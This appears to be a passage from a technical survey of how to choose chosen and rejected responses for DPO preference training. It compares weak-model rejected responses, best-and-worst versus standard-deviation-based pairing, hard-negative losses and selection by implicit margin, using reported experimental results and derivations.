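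Training the 14B policy against its own mistakes mainly made it less consistent. It solved the exercise in 58.2% of attempts, compared with 62.6% when a 3B model supplied the mistakes. But the share of exercises it solved at least once in four attempts was almost the same, 73.7% against 74.0%. When it always took the most probable next token, the scores were 63.3% and 64.3%. So the policy could still solve nearly as many exercises, but its random samples were less reliable.

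The advantage of smaller models was less consistent on other tests. The 32B policy averaged 53.9% on four outside coding benchmarks when trained with mistakes from its original version, and 52.8% with mistakes from the 0.5B model. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, the 72B policy scored 91.8% when trained with its own mistakes. It scored 91.5% to 91.7% with mistakes from three of the four smaller Qwen models, and 92.7% with mistakes from the fourth, the 32B model.

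To check that the source caused the difference, Cai and colleagues mixed rejected responses from Llama-3.2-1B with those from the original 14B model, assigning them to exercises at random. The 14B policy scored 59.73% when none of the rejected responses came from the small model, 61.58% when 25% did, 62.04% at 50%, 62.67% at 75% and 63.28% at 100%. Replacing a quarter of the rejected responses produced about half of the total gain.

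### Do the rejected responses have to answer the prompt?

Cai and colleagues tested whether these gains come from the policy learning what is wrong with a particular answer by using rejected responses unrelated to the exercise. In one version, they took the small model's code for a different exercise, renamed its main function to match the current one, and kept the code only if it failed the current exercise's tests. In another, they also shuffled the code's tokens so that it was no longer a working program. A third version used gibberish of the same length.

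| Rejected response | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.30 | 60.89 | 64.50 | 65.00 |
| Gibberish | 57.37 | 60.92 | 64.52 | 65.24 |
| Shuffled code for another exercise | 57.90 | 61.65 | 65.20 | 65.69 |
| Code for another exercise | 58.65 | 61.97 | 65.25 | 66.36 |
| Code for the same exercise | 58.53 | 62.63 | 65.53 | 67.53 |

At every model size, using code for the wrong exercise as the rejected response produced more than half of the gain. Gibberish had almost no effect except on the 7B policy, so the rejected text has to resemble code but doesn't have to attempt the problem. The differences between rows are small. With 5,000 exercises and four attempts at each, each score has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.7 points from sampling alone. Shuffled code beat gibberish at all four sizes, but by only 0.45 to 0.73 points.

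These controls give another reason to distrust the implicit margin. DPO suppressed gibberish more strongly than any real code, but the policy learned the least from the gibberish.

### Why the policy's own mistakes made poor rejected responses

Cai and colleagues suspected that the policy's own mistakes were too probable under the reference model. For each policy, they measured the average log probability per token of every source's rejected responses. The trained policy tended to be worse when this average was higher, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Each correlation is based on only five to eight sources, which also differ in other ways.

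They therefore ran a more controlled test with the 14B policy. Each source wrote eight candidates per exercise, from which they selected three: one by a method that favoured improbable candidates, one by a method that favoured probable candidates, and one at random. They kept an exercise only if the three candidates passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With candidates from the 1.5B model, the policy scored 63.14% when the selection favoured improbable candidates, 62.39% when it was random, and 61.88% when it favoured probable ones. For all five sources, the policy scored higher with improbable candidates than with probable ones, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

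But probability can't be the whole explanation. The improbable candidates from the original 14B model had an average log probability of −0.363 per token, slightly lower than the −0.344 of random candidates from the 1.5B model. Yet they led to a score of only 59.9%, compared with 62.4% for the 1.5B model's candidates.

In theory, the policy's own mistakes should be excellent rejected responses, at least at first. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and $g$ the gradient of a response's log probability. The average of $g$ over the policy's own responses is always zero, because the probabilities must keep adding up to one. Splitting that average into right and wrong responses gives

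$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \text{wrong}\,] \;=\; \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p}.$$

Lowering the probability of the policy's own wrong responses therefore moves the parameters in the direction that raises its success rate fastest, but only while those responses come from the current policy. Cai and colleagues collected them once, before a single DPO stage. As training continued, DPO kept lowering the probability of text that the policy had been likely to write, and probably of similar correct responses too. That would explain the unreliable sampling. Collecting new mistakes more often might avoid the problem, but their experiment didn't test this.

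### When the chosen response matters most

Pan and colleagues came to a different conclusion, that the quality of the rejected response matters rather little. Their argument starts from the earlier result that the best policy under the DPO loss is a reweighted reference model. With $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ as the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, its exact form is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

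If the chosen source rarely writes certain bad responses, changing how often the rejected source writes them has little effect on this policy. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best policy equals the chosen distribution. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

The formula doesn't imply that limit at the usual values of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong response. Chosen responses are right 60% of the time, rejected ones are right 50% of the time, and the reference model's responses are right 80% of the time. The ratio favours the right response by a factor of (0.6/0.5)/(0.4/0.5) = 1.5. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of a right answer rise from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the probability exceeds 99%.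 The policy ends up far better than its chosen responses, while fine-tuning on those responses would pull it down towards 60%. Real training stops well before this optimum but moves in the same direction.

Coverage, meaning which responses appear in the data, is a stronger reason to care which model writes the chosen responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Their proof ignores that, in a real network, training on one response can change the probability of others. When they trained a model on one pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. Still, they recommend sampling from the improved policy in each round, so that better responses enter the data.

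Kim and colleagues also show that a response gains probability if it wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. Just after the reference model is reset, the predicted chance of winning is 50% for every response, so a mediocre response compared only with bad ones will become more likely. This is a drawback of weak rejected responses, and it makes good chosen responses more important.

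Pan and colleagues' experiments used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. A large reward model sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, they held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other:

| What varied | Length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| Rejected response, from second-best to worst (chosen: best) | 33.6, 34.2, 34.5, 36.5% |
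| Chosen response, from second-worst to best (rejected: worst) | 25.8, 26.7, 30.9, 36.5% |

Changing the chosen response also changes the gap between it and the rejected response, so further tests separated the two effects. Better chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were held fixed.

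They also paired fixed chosen responses with rejected ones that the current policy generated anew throughout training. For small $\beta$, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, because the gradients of the policy's own responses average to zero. The win rates were indeed similar, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning. A shrinking gap between chosen and rejected responses does little harm here, since the policy learns almost entirely by imitation. But for the same reason, the policy can't learn much more once it has caught up with the source of the chosen responses.

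### Learning from pairs weaker than the policy

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from two responses that are both worse than its own, provided that the chosen response is better than the rejected one in a useful way. If they are right, the quality of the chosen responses does not strictly limit how good the policy can become. They tested the hypothesis first on the number of bold headings in a response and then on general quality.

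Their main experiment also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. In each pair, a small model wrote the chosen response, a smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected response, and nobody checked which was better.

| Preference pairs | Average score of the chosen model | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
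| Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The original pairs came from much stronger models, and GPT-4o had labelled them at a cost of about $10,000. Training on the best of the cheap datasets worked just as well. Even responses from the 1.5B model improved the policy, although that model scored more than 11 points below it.

Geng and colleagues also tried pairs with the policy's own response as the chosen one, much as in anchored rejection. Training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of Llama-3.2-3B raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the score to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but it came from chosen responses that the policy could already write.

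To find out how large the gap needs to be, they formed all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and trained the policy on each. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from every model on a scale of 1 to 5. The policy's gains grew with the difference between the two models' average scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. This figure comes from one judge and one starting policy, and it is an average over a whole dataset, so it shouldn't be used as a cut-off for individual pairs.

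Two pairings made the policy worse, one with 72B responses chosen over 32B responses and the other with 72B over 14B. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the harm came from lowering the probability of rejected responses that were much better than the policy's own.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the parameters of the policy, the chosen source and the rejected source point in the true direction, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A small step on the pairs improves the policy if

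$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0 N \;>\; 0,$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the two sources points towards the policy's existing errors. The first term depends on the gap between the sources and not on how good either one is. In a model with many parameters, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $N$ is usually close to zero. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, in which case $N$ could be larger.

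Over repeated training, the factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ shrinks as the policy improves, from 0.75 at $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ to 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. The policy therefore learns less and less from a fixed pair of sources, and small errors in the sources can eventually outweigh the benefit.

### Later uses of weak pairs

Others have since used the recipe on models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a preference stage in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Further fine-tuning on the 32B model's responses made the policy worse, but the same responses were useful in pairs. The 7B version of Olmo 3 rose from 69.6% to 74.6% on AIME 2024 and from 67.8% to 75.1% on a coding benchmark, but fell from 94.4% to 92.4% on an easier mathematics test. Stopping early was important,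 so the developers tuned the number of pairs as well as the learning rate.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a 3B model for the rejected responses and progressively stronger models for the chosen ones. The prompts were all mathematics problems, but mathematics scores hardly changed, while science and coding scores improved. A larger gap in strength between the two models may therefore improve general reasoning habits more than skills the policy has already mastered.

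They also tested how much correct labels matter. The policy, Nemotron-8B, scored about 71.1% in mathematics before this training. Training on pairs with a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one raised this to 73.0%, while training on pairs with two incorrect answers raised it to 71.9%. Even training the policy to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones improved its score slightly. At most 1.1 points of the 1.9-point gain therefore depended on which answers were correct. Like the results with code for the wrong exercise, this suggests that part of what DPO teaches isn't specific to the pair. But reversed labels did harm in Geng and colleagues' experiment, so these results aren't enough to conclude that labels don't matter.

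Preference pairs from several weak sources are hard to combine. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from several model families. Training on one family after another left the model worse than before, and mixing all the pairs was worse than using the best family alone. Training a separate small set of additional weights on each family's pairs and then merging these sets worked better. It gained 6.8 points on reasoning tasks, 2.1 more than the best single family. On information-search tasks, DPO also lowered the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%, which Sun and colleagues fixed by switching to a method that also imitates the chosen response.

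### What reconciles the results

Much of the disagreement about rejected responses arises because studies varied different things. Pan and colleagues varied how bad the rejected response was, while Cai and colleagues varied which model wrote it. Quality made little difference in either experiment. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the 14B policy scored between 61.6% and 62.6% whether the mistakes came from a 0.5B model or a 7B one, and its score dropped only when they came from the policy itself or its original version. So a developer probably doesn't need to look for especially good or bad rejected responses, but should be careful about lowering the probability of text that the policy itself tends to write.

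That warning applies mainly when another model writes the chosen response and the current policy writes the rejected one. The loss then pushes the policy away from its whole way of writing, including the parts that are correct. If the policy writes both, its habits appear in both responses and largely cancel out. Cai and colleagues didn't test such pairs, so their results are not evidence against the fresh on-policy pairs that worked well for Lanchantin and colleagues. Using a small model to write the rejected response avoids most of this harm, because the policy rarely writes like the small model. However, the policy can learn other shortcuts from pairs written by different models, and such shortcuts have caused failures in safety training.

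The gap in ability between the two models needs to be larger when nobody checks the labels. When Geng and colleagues compared their size-based labels with GPT-4o's judgements, the two agreed on 80.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o was right and the errors were random, the average update kept about 61% of its full strength. Two models of nearly equal ability would give labels close to chance, which may be part of the reason that small gaps led to so little improvement. An automatic checker removes this problem because it can prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one even if the models that wrote them are equally good. Using GPT-4o as the judge brought no overall benefit, with an average of 62.9 against 63.4 for the size rule, which is less surprising given that the gap between the 3B and 1.5B models was already wide enough for unchecked labels.

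Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses kept helping, while Geng and colleagues found that they brought little further benefit once they were as good as the policy's own. Both started from the same model, so the policy can't explain the difference. The benchmarks may explain some of it. Going from the second-worst to the best chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K, and Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven tests, most of them more like GSM8K than AlpacaEval. The two findings would also be consistent if Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses were worse than the policy's own, because Geng and colleagues found that quality matters below that level.

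Results also conflict on whether to use the policy's own responses as the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues found that making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good. In Cai and colleagues' mixtures, the score fell with every additional quarter of rejected responses that came from the policy's original version. The first experiment used open-ended requests and the second used code with strict tests, but neither shows whether this difference explains the conflicting results.

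Nearly all of these experiments also used a single stage of training, so they don't show how long a source stays useful over many rounds. At the start of a round, a developer can check whether a source is still useful by doing short training runs that use the same prompts and chosen responses but two or three different sources of rejected responses. The comparison should also include a run that fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses alone. If that run does as well as the others, the rejected responses are adding nothing, however large the gap between chosen and rejected responses appears.

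## Picking a pair from a set of scored responses

After choosing the prompts and models, the developer has a set of scored responses for each prompt and must pick two to form a pair. Best-and-worst pairing picks the two with the widest score gap. Sampling more responses widens that gap, so it seems like a simple remedy when the policy's responses become similar.

### What more samples buy

Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The expected gap between the best and worst response is then about $2.3s$ for 5 samples and $5.5s$ for 200, so 40 times as many samples make the gap only 2.4 times as wide. If training halves $s$, the developer needs about 60 samples to restore the gap that 5 gave before, and about 2,500 if $s$ falls to a third.

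Those figures are for the gap in the labeller's scores, and the true gap takes more samples to restore. Suppose the labeller's errors are as large as the real differences in quality, and training then halves those differences but not the errors. Under the earlier model of a noisy labeller, restoring the true gap would take about 5,000 samples.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether a wider gap helps at all. They used four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a version they had fine-tuned themselves and in its developer's instruction-tuned version. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback many times, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-corrected win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval before training, the results were:

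| Samples per prompt | Expected gap | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.1s$ | 31.9% |
| 5 | $2.3s$ | 45.2% |
| 20 | $3.7s$ | 46.9% |
| 60 | $4.6s$ | 43.0% |
| 200 | $5.5s$ | 43.1% |
| 400 | $5.9s$ | 42.0% |

Going from 2 to 5 samples raised the win rate by 13 points, but beyond 20 samples the policy got worse while the gap kept widening. With 805 instructions, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so the later drop is probably real, but the small rise from 5 to 20 may not be. Of the other three models, Mistral-7B-Instruct gained slightly before declining, and the two fine-tuned base models fluctuated.

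### Twenty-one ways to form a pair

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and marked seven positions in the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They took the response closest to each position and trained a separate policy on each pair of positions. This produced 21 datasets for each of the four models, or 84 policies.

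In most cases, the best pairing was a preferred response at $+2s$ and a rejected one at $-2s$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five samples. Pairs with a small gap did badly, with $+2s$ over $+1s$ giving only 34.63%. Still, none of the 84 policies was worse than its starting model.

They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt:

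| Position of the rejected response | Win rate, highest chosen | Win rate, $+2s$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $-2s$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $-1s$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $+1s$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $+2s$ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should come from $-2s$, but their results support a looser rule. When the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, taking the rejected response from every position between $-2s$ and the mean gave nearly the same result, and only the two ends of the range did badly. Similarly, in an earlier comparison that Pan and colleagues cite, pairing the best response with a random other response worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Random selection is often a strong baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, in online DPO with models of up to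 7 billion parameters, it matched the win rates of a selection method that took about 20 times as long.

Picking a rejected response with a score near the top probably fails because the labels become unreliable. If the labeller's errors are as large as the real differences, the label is right about 76% of the time when the two scores are one standard deviation apart, 92% of the time at two, and almost always at four.

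The drop in win rate from 48.1% to 43.1% when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one, rather than the one nearest $-2s$, is more surprising. Among 200 normally distributed scores, the response nearest $-2s$ is roughly the fifth lowest, and the lowest is on average only about $0.75s$ below it. The lowest-scoring responses may therefore have a different kind of flaw, such as breaking off early or switching language. A policy can learn to avoid such responses without learning much about quality, just as most policies in Cai and colleagues' experiments learned almost nothing from gibberish. A developer can check this guess by reading a few dozen of the lowest-scoring responses.

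Rejected responses at $-3s$ and $-4s$ did about as badly as the lowest-scoring response, with win rates of 44.1% and 43.6%, but this adds little evidence. If the scores are normally distributed, about three in four sets of 200 responses contain nothing below $-3s$, so the response closest to that point is usually the lowest one anyway.

### Underfitting and overfitting

Xiao and colleagues also compared training losses for six datasets that all used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. With a rejected response at $+2s$, the loss stopped falling early. They interpret this as underfitting, meaning that the policy could not learn to tell the two responses apart. Wider gaps generally gave a lower loss and a better policy, but the lowest-scoring rejected responses gave the lowest loss and a worse policy. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 400 under best-and-worst pairing had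 the same effect, which they call overfitting.

The policy is more likely to have learned a simple feature that identifies very bad responses, and is of little use elsewhere, than to have memorised its training examples. Memorisation, which is what overfitting usually means, is unlikely here because DPO went through the data only once. Training software normally computes the loss on a batch before updating the policy on it, so a low loss meant that the policy was correctly ranking pairs it had not yet trained on. If the policy had learned such a feature, testing on held-out pairs built by the same rule wouldn't reveal the problem, because the policy would rank those correctly too.

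They also explain this mathematically. The gap between the best and worst scores grows roughly as $2s\sqrt{2\log n}$ with the number of samples $n$. They put this gap into the DPO loss and conclude that the loss levels off when $n$ is large, leaving little to learn. The formula overestimates the gap at these sample sizes, giving $3.6s$ instead of $2.3s$ for 5 samples and $6.5s$ instead of $5.5s$ for 200. More importantly, the argument replaces the implicit margin in the DPO loss with the gap in the reward model's scores, but a wide score gap weakens the signal only if the policy learns the pair quickly.

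### Taking the rejected response from a small sample

Xiao and colleagues ultimately recommend using the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected response and the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen response. With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, the gains levelled off.

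The worst of 5 responses lies on average only about $1.2s$ below the mean and reaches $-2s$ on about one prompt in nine, though they describe it as a stand-in for a response at $-2s$. The worst response would average $-2s$ with about 27 samples. Using the worst of 5 still works, probably because any position between $-2s$ and the mean is good enough.

This rule does little to reopen a shrinking gap. If $s$ halves, even the best of 2,500 samples only just restores the gap that 5 samples gave before. The rule does improve the chosen response, which averages $1.2s$ above the mean with 5 samples and $2.7s$ with 200. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that larger sets help mainly by supplying better chosen responses.

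The extra sampling takes a lot of compute for a small gain. Pairing the best of 400 responses with one at $-2s$ gave a win rate of 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% by pairing the best and worst of five, while the earlier researchers whose setup they followed had reported 48.2%. The gain was therefore about 1 to 4 points for 80 times as much sampling. A developer who draws eight responses per prompt has little reason to abandon best-and-worst pairing, since the worst of eight is on average $1.4s$ below the mean, well inside the range that works.

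All these rules rely on the score to find a suitable bad response as well as a good one. A score that reliably picks the best response may still rank the others poorly. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared two ways of scoring the same pool of responses with the same critic model, and used each to build 4,000 pairs. After identical DPO training, the policy trained on one set of pairs reached its target at a rate of 0.311 per draw, and the policy trained on the other at 0.134. A developer who has tested a reward model only on choosing the best response should therefore check how it ranks the rest.

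### Hard Preference Sampling

The rules so far avoid rejected responses that score almost as well as the chosen one, whereas hard-negative mining looks for them. Hard Preference Sampling (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *HPS*) applies this idea to preference training. It is meant for safety training, where a loss that learns from a full ranking also trains the policy to prefer a harmful response to an even more harmful one. Its loss instead places the best response above all the others.

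Let $N$ be the number of other responses, $r_i$ the reward model's score for response $i$, and $m_i$ the implicit margin of the best response over it. The loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + N\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\big[e^{-m_i}\big]\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}.$$

The distribution $q$ determines which rejected responses count most, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours high scores. At $\gamma = 5$, a response that scores one point higher than another is about 150 times as likely to come up. To save computation, Zou and colleagues draw only one rejected response per prompt from $q$. If its implicit margin is $m$, the loss becomes

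$$\log\big(1 + N e^{-m}\big) = -\log\sigma(m - \log N).$$

This is the DPO loss with a required margin of $\log N$, much like the constant $\delta$ in the triplet loss. With 100 responses, $N$ is 99 and $\log N$ is about 4.6. A pair with an implicit margin of 0 then has a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.5, and its weight falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 4.6. The method therefore changes both which response DPO rejects and how much weight it gives each pair.

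Zou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones. For $n$ responses to each of $P$ prompts, the bound scales as $n/\sqrt{P}$, compared with $n^2/\sqrt{P}$ for a loss that uses the full ranking. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the comparison is not with ordinary DPO. Both bounds also increase with the number of responses.

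They also prove that as $\gamma$ increases, minimising the loss approaches maximising the margin over the hardest rejected response, meaning the one with the highest implicit reward. The proof treats implicit reward as interchangeable with the reward model's score, which $q$ uses to select responses. Explicit and implicit margins are only weakly correlated, so the response selected by $q$ may not be the one with the highest implicit reward.

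In the main experiment, they trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Another model generated 100 responses per prompt. They raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, so the rejected responses went from the worst to nearly the best. Ordinary DPO used the best and worst of the same 100 responses.

The average margin on test pairs, measured without $\beta$, was 2.72 with the new method and 0.35 with DPO. But a separate reward model scored the two policies' responses almost identically, at 0.430 and 0.431. The new method's margin also grew with the number of responses, from 0.60 with 5 to 2.72 with 100, as expected from a required margin of $\log N$. So a larger margin is weak evidence that the hard negatives helped.

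Direct comparisons were more favourable to the new method. A judge model preferred its responses 58.7% of the time and DPO's 13.6%, with ties in the rest. People rated answers to 30 questions 3.93 out of 5 for the new method and 3.82 for DPO. The policy probably did improve, but it is hard to say why, because the baseline used the worst of 100 responses as the rejected one. Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest this is a poor choice. A better test would compare hard negatives with rejected responses from the middle of the range, using the same loss.

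By the end of the $\gamma$ schedule, many of the pairs may have been near-ties. Among 100 normally distributed scores, the second highest is on average 0.36 standard deviations below the highest. If the labeller's errors are as large as the real differences among the responses, the label on such a pair is right about 60% of the time.

### Using several rejected responses at once

If all the available responses already have scores, the developer can train on several rejected ones together. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive a loss for this by treating preference training as fitting a probability model to good responses. Such a model needs a normalising constant, like $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO. The rejected responses serve as a sample for estimating it, which gives the loss

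$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

With one rejected response, this is the DPO loss. With several, the weight on rejected response $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{-m_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j}}.$$

For three rejected responses with implicit margins of 0, 2 and 5, the weights are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.003. The hardest response, with a margin of 0, gets almost nine-tenths of the total weight. This is useful if that response really is worse than the chosen one, but harmful if it is a false negative.

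The derivation also gives a reason to choose hard negatives. Responses with high implicit rewards contribute most to the gradient of the normalising constant, so Chen and colleagues sample rejected responses in proportion to the exponential of their implicit reward. Just after the reference model is reset, all implicit rewards are zero, so every candidate is equally likely to be picked. The theory assumes that chosen responses come from the ideal policy, but the best of a few samples usually does not.

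Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, got the best results with three negatives for each good answer. They trained models that answer questions about images, and their negatives were wrong images rather than rejected responses. The loss made a good answer more probable with the right image than with the wrong ones. One or two wrong images were too few, and five lowered the score on one of three benchmarks.

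They chose wrong images that differed from the correct image and from one another in several ways, such as objects, colours and layout. They combined this with importance sampling, which draws examples from a convenient distribution and divides each one's contribution by the chance of drawing it, to correct for drawing some more often than others.

Choosing the three most similar images worked less well than choosing a varied selection. The smaller of the two Qwen models then made things up in 19.8% of its answers on one test, compared with 16.7% for random images and 13.5% for the varied selection. For the larger model, the rates were 12.5% for similar images, 16.7% for random images and 11.5% for the varied selection. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 96 questions, so the larger model's results for similar and varied images differ by a single answer, and similarity alone was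 clearly a poor rule only for the smaller model.

The best number may be different for text. Eight responses from one policy often repeat the same mistake, so a third rejected response may add little new information. *AMPO* (2025) addresses this by sampling many responses from the policy, selecting a small subset, and training on several chosen and rejected responses together.

### Similar to the chosen response but measurably worse

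None of the rules for hard negatives described so far checks that the rejected response is really worse. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this check into the selection in *Beyond the Vacuum*. Their model learns to rewrite web documents so that AI search engines cite them more. Each candidate response is a combination of 15 rewriting strategies, such as adding statistics or shortening the text. They tried up to 50 combinations per document and measured the effect of each five times to get a mean score and a standard error.

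The combination with the highest mean becomes the chosen option, provided that it clearly beats leaving the document alone. Another combination can be the rejected option only if

$$\frac{\mu_c - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_c^2 + \mathrm{SE}_i^2}} > 1.86,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$ are the two means and $\mathrm{SE}_c$ and $\mathrm{SE}_i$ their standard errors. Among the combinations that pass, the rule takes the one that differs from the chosen option in the fewest strategies. With standard errors of 1 and a chosen mean of 30, a combination with a mean of 28.5 is too close to call, at 1.06. One with a mean of 27 passes, at 2.12.

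The threshold corresponds to a 5% error rate for a single comparison planned in advance. But here the chosen option is the highest of up to 50 noisy means, so its score is probably too high. If all 50 options were equally good, about a third of the others would still appear significantly worse than the highest. Requiring the chosen option to beat the original document removes many of these cases, but not all. Measuring the two selected options again would be a better safeguard.

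This rule comes closest to semi-hard mining because it looks for a negative that is similar to the positive but clearly worse. Semi-hard mining uses the model's own ranking to decide which is worse, whereas this rule uses repeated outside measurements. Taking rejected responses from between $-2s$ and the mean also avoids both extremes, but it resembles semi-hard mining less because it ignores how similar the two texts are. Hard Preference Sampling at high $\gamma$ and the loss with several rejected responses are closer to ordinary hard-negative mining and share its risk of false negatives.

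A model may learn little from even a correctly labelled hard pair if the two texts are too short and too alike. When Sourirajan and colleagues trained on bare lists of strategies, DPO scored 23.92 on their measure of how prominently the search engine cited the document, no better than the 24.12 from supervised fine-tuning alone. When they added an explanation to each list, based on the measured results, fine-tuning scored 29.27 and DPO raised that to 32.62, so DPO helped only once the paired texts differed in more than a few strategy names.

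To use this rule for ordinary responses, a developer needs an estimate of the labeller's error. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so rescoring doesn't help estimate that error. If a judge model samples its verdicts, the developer can have it score each response five times and use the variation in scores to identify which responses are reliably worse than the preferred one. The developer can then pick the one whose wording is closest to the preferred response.

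## Selecting pairs by what the model has already learned

Selecting pairs by the labeller's scores alone can yield pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. Such pairs can be identified by their implicit margin. Some researchers recommend choosing pairs with small implicit margins, on which the policy has the most left to learn, while others recommend pairs with large ones because their labels are more reliable.

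Suppose the policy has written six responses to a prompt. The developer has a reward model's score for each, and also its implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the shift $s(y)$:

| Response | Reward model's score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 1.20 |
| B | 7.6 | 1.18 |
| C | 6.0 | 1.10 |
| D | 5.5 | −0.20 |
| E | 4.0 | −1.40 |
| F | 0.5 | −7.00 |

Best-and-worst pairing selects the pair A over F. Their implicit rewards differ by 8.2, which gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.0003, so the policy would learn almost nothing from it. The pair with the smallest implicit margin is A over B, with a margin of 0.02 and a weight of 0.495. But the scores of A and B differ by only 0.4, so the label may well be wrong.

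### Evidence for small implicit margins

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, ran an early test of selection by implicit margin. They trained Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning and one stage of DPO, then used it to generate eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. They selected pairs by the size of the implicit margin and ignored its sign, because the pairs had not yet been labeled. PairRM, a model that ranks responses, then labeled the selected pairs in place of human annotators.

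For the same number of labels, the pair with the smallest margin worked better than a random pair, and the pair with the largest margin worked worse. The order was the same when one random pair per prompt was chosen first and these pairs were ranked across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the policy worse, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins to the rest made it clearly better.

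They argue that this is because a policy benefits most from labels on pairs it is uncertain about. In support, they report that the policy's own ordering agreed with PairRM's on 54% to 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 61% to 63% of the largest-margin ones. These figures treat PairRM's labels as correct, so they measure the policy's accuracy, not the accuracy of the labels.

They also suggest why the largest margins did harm. The policy disagreed with the label on 37% to 39% of those pairs, and DPO gives such pairs a weight close to 1. Suppose every margin has a size of 2 and the policy agrees with 62% of the labels. DPO then gives each agreement a weight of 0.12 and each disagreement a weight of 0.88, so the disagreements supply 82% of the total weight, and any wrong labels among them would dominate the update.

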